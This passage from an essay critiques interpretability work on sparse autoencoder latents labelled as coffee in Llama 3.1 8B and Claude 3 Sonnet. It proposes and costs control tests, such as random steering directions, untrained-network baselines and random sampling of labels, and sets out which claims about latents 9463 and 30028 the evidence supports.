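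Anthropic did compare latents with baselines elsewhere in the paper. Claude 3 Opus labelled 100 randomly chosen latents and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activity on new text, and its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents on average. In a few case studies, directions made by subtracting one set of activations from another usually failed to steer the model as intended, even where latents succeeded. Those directions came from only a handful of examples, though, and *AxBench* later found that the same method beat autoencoder latents when given 144 examples.

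### What the missing tests would cost

Most of the missing tests on Llama would be cheap. The following figures are rough estimates for one data-centre chip.

Writing down the claim and its thresholds takes an afternoon. The noise test, with random vectors matched to layer 18's activations, takes minutes. Suitable baselines would be searching for a list of coffee words, for detection, and simply asking the model to write about coffee, for steering. The two baselines together might take a day.

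A proper test on fresh text needs a set like the 400 passages used for the rain label, with near misses such as coffins, tea, cafés without coffee and the word "toffee". Two readers would each need about seven hours, at a minute per passage. The intervention would use 200 openings, each continued at four strengths for the latent and for each of twenty random directions, which makes 16,800 continuations. At 70 tokens each, the length Ronge and colleagues used, that is about 1.2 million tokens, which would take less than an hour to generate.

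The untrained network is the most expensive comparison because it needs its own autoencoder. Training one on 500 million tokens from layer 18 takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which can be done in less than a day. Repeating this for twenty random copies of the network might take a week and cost a few hundred dollars.

That test would probably give different results for the two latents. Heap and colleagues found latents for single words in untrained networks, so a latent for "coff" could easily turn up in one. An untrained network has not learned that the Japanese and English words for coffee are related, so latent 9463's response to Japanese is the result most likely to pass the test.

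Only Anthropic could run these tests on Claude 3 Sonnet. It could repeat the analysis with its smallest dictionary, which has about a million latents, instead of the one with 34 million that contains the bridge latent.

### The same standard for the critics

Ronge and colleagues write that they lack the resources to be exhaustive or even representative, and that they chose examples to caution against hasty generalization. Examples chosen this way can't show how common wrong labels are. The 32 dictionaries contain 1,048,576 latents, so even if 99.99 per cent of the labels were correct, about 105 would be wrong, more than a paper needs for its examples. The researchers report that bad examples were easy to find, which suggests a much higher error rate, but they don't report how many latents they looked at.

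A random sample would settle this for both sides. If somebody tested 100 random latents from layer 18 and 60 of the labels passed, the true proportion would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent. At twenty minutes each, the tests would take about 33 hours.

Their steering results also lack controls. In one example, a tennis latent at a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. In another, a latent about pigeons changed a hummingbird to an American robin. Any small disturbance might switch the model from one common answer to another, though the researchers treat these changes as unexpected effects of steering. Even without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" differently in two tables, once with mojito recipes and once with memories of mojitos, although the settings were supposed to be fixed. Steering with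 a latent about coffee's cultural significance removed coffee from a description of breakfast at −1 but not at −2.

The coffin result needs the same control. "Casket" is an obvious second choice in a sentence about a funeral, and −20 is a large change. Testing twenty random directions of the same size would show how often the model makes that switch anyway. Even without this control, the latent's activity on "coffin" is a counterexample to the label.

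The paper also has two smaller slips, neither of which affects the results. It names o4-mini as the model that wrote the labels, but Neuronpedia, which hosts them, lists GPT-4o mini for at least two of the coffee latents. It also gives one of the five coffee latents in layer 18 two different numbers, 17305 and 17350.

The difference in models is more serious. Ronge and colleagues couldn't use Anthropic's model, so they had to repeat the study on a smaller one. Scholars who re-run a study of novels can usually get the same books. When Da recomputed Long and So's type-token ratio, they could dispute her method but not her choice of novels. Ronge and colleagues' success with latent 9463 shows that the method works outside Anthropic, but their failures could come from the method, the smaller model or the dictionary.

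The dictionary's size is a plausible cause. Anthropic's largest dictionary had 1,024 times as many latents for a single layer as the one the critics used, although about 65 per cent of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. A larger dictionary might have separate latents for coffee shops and coffins. The critics could have partly checked this with the version of Llama Scope that has four times as many latents per layer.

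But Anthropic can't use the difference in models as a complete defence, since nobody outside the company can examine the original model. Ronge and colleagues argue that companies working on private models therefore have a greater duty to report their failures as well as their successes. That seems right, especially for a claim that outsiders can test only on other models.

### The strongest claim for each latent

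The evidence supports the claim that latent 9463 in Llama 3.1 8B responds to many common coffee words in English and to coffee terms in at least one language with a different script, and that adding its direction at moderate strength can make the model write about coffee. It doesn't yet support calling the latent the model's concept of coffee, because the latent misses some coffee terms, may respond to fragments of spelling, and shares its layer with four others with similar labels. Nobody has shown how much the model depends on this latent without steering.

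The label "references to coffee" is wrong for latent 30028, because the latent responds to "coff" in words that have nothing to do with coffee. It may also help the model write words that begin with "coff". That would explain both the casket and the cups of coffee, but the explanation came after the results and needs its own test. One simple test would be to turn the latent up while the model continues a sentence about a cold. If the spelling explanation is right, the model should write "coffee" or "coffin" more often than before, even where they make little sense, but should not write "coughing" more often.
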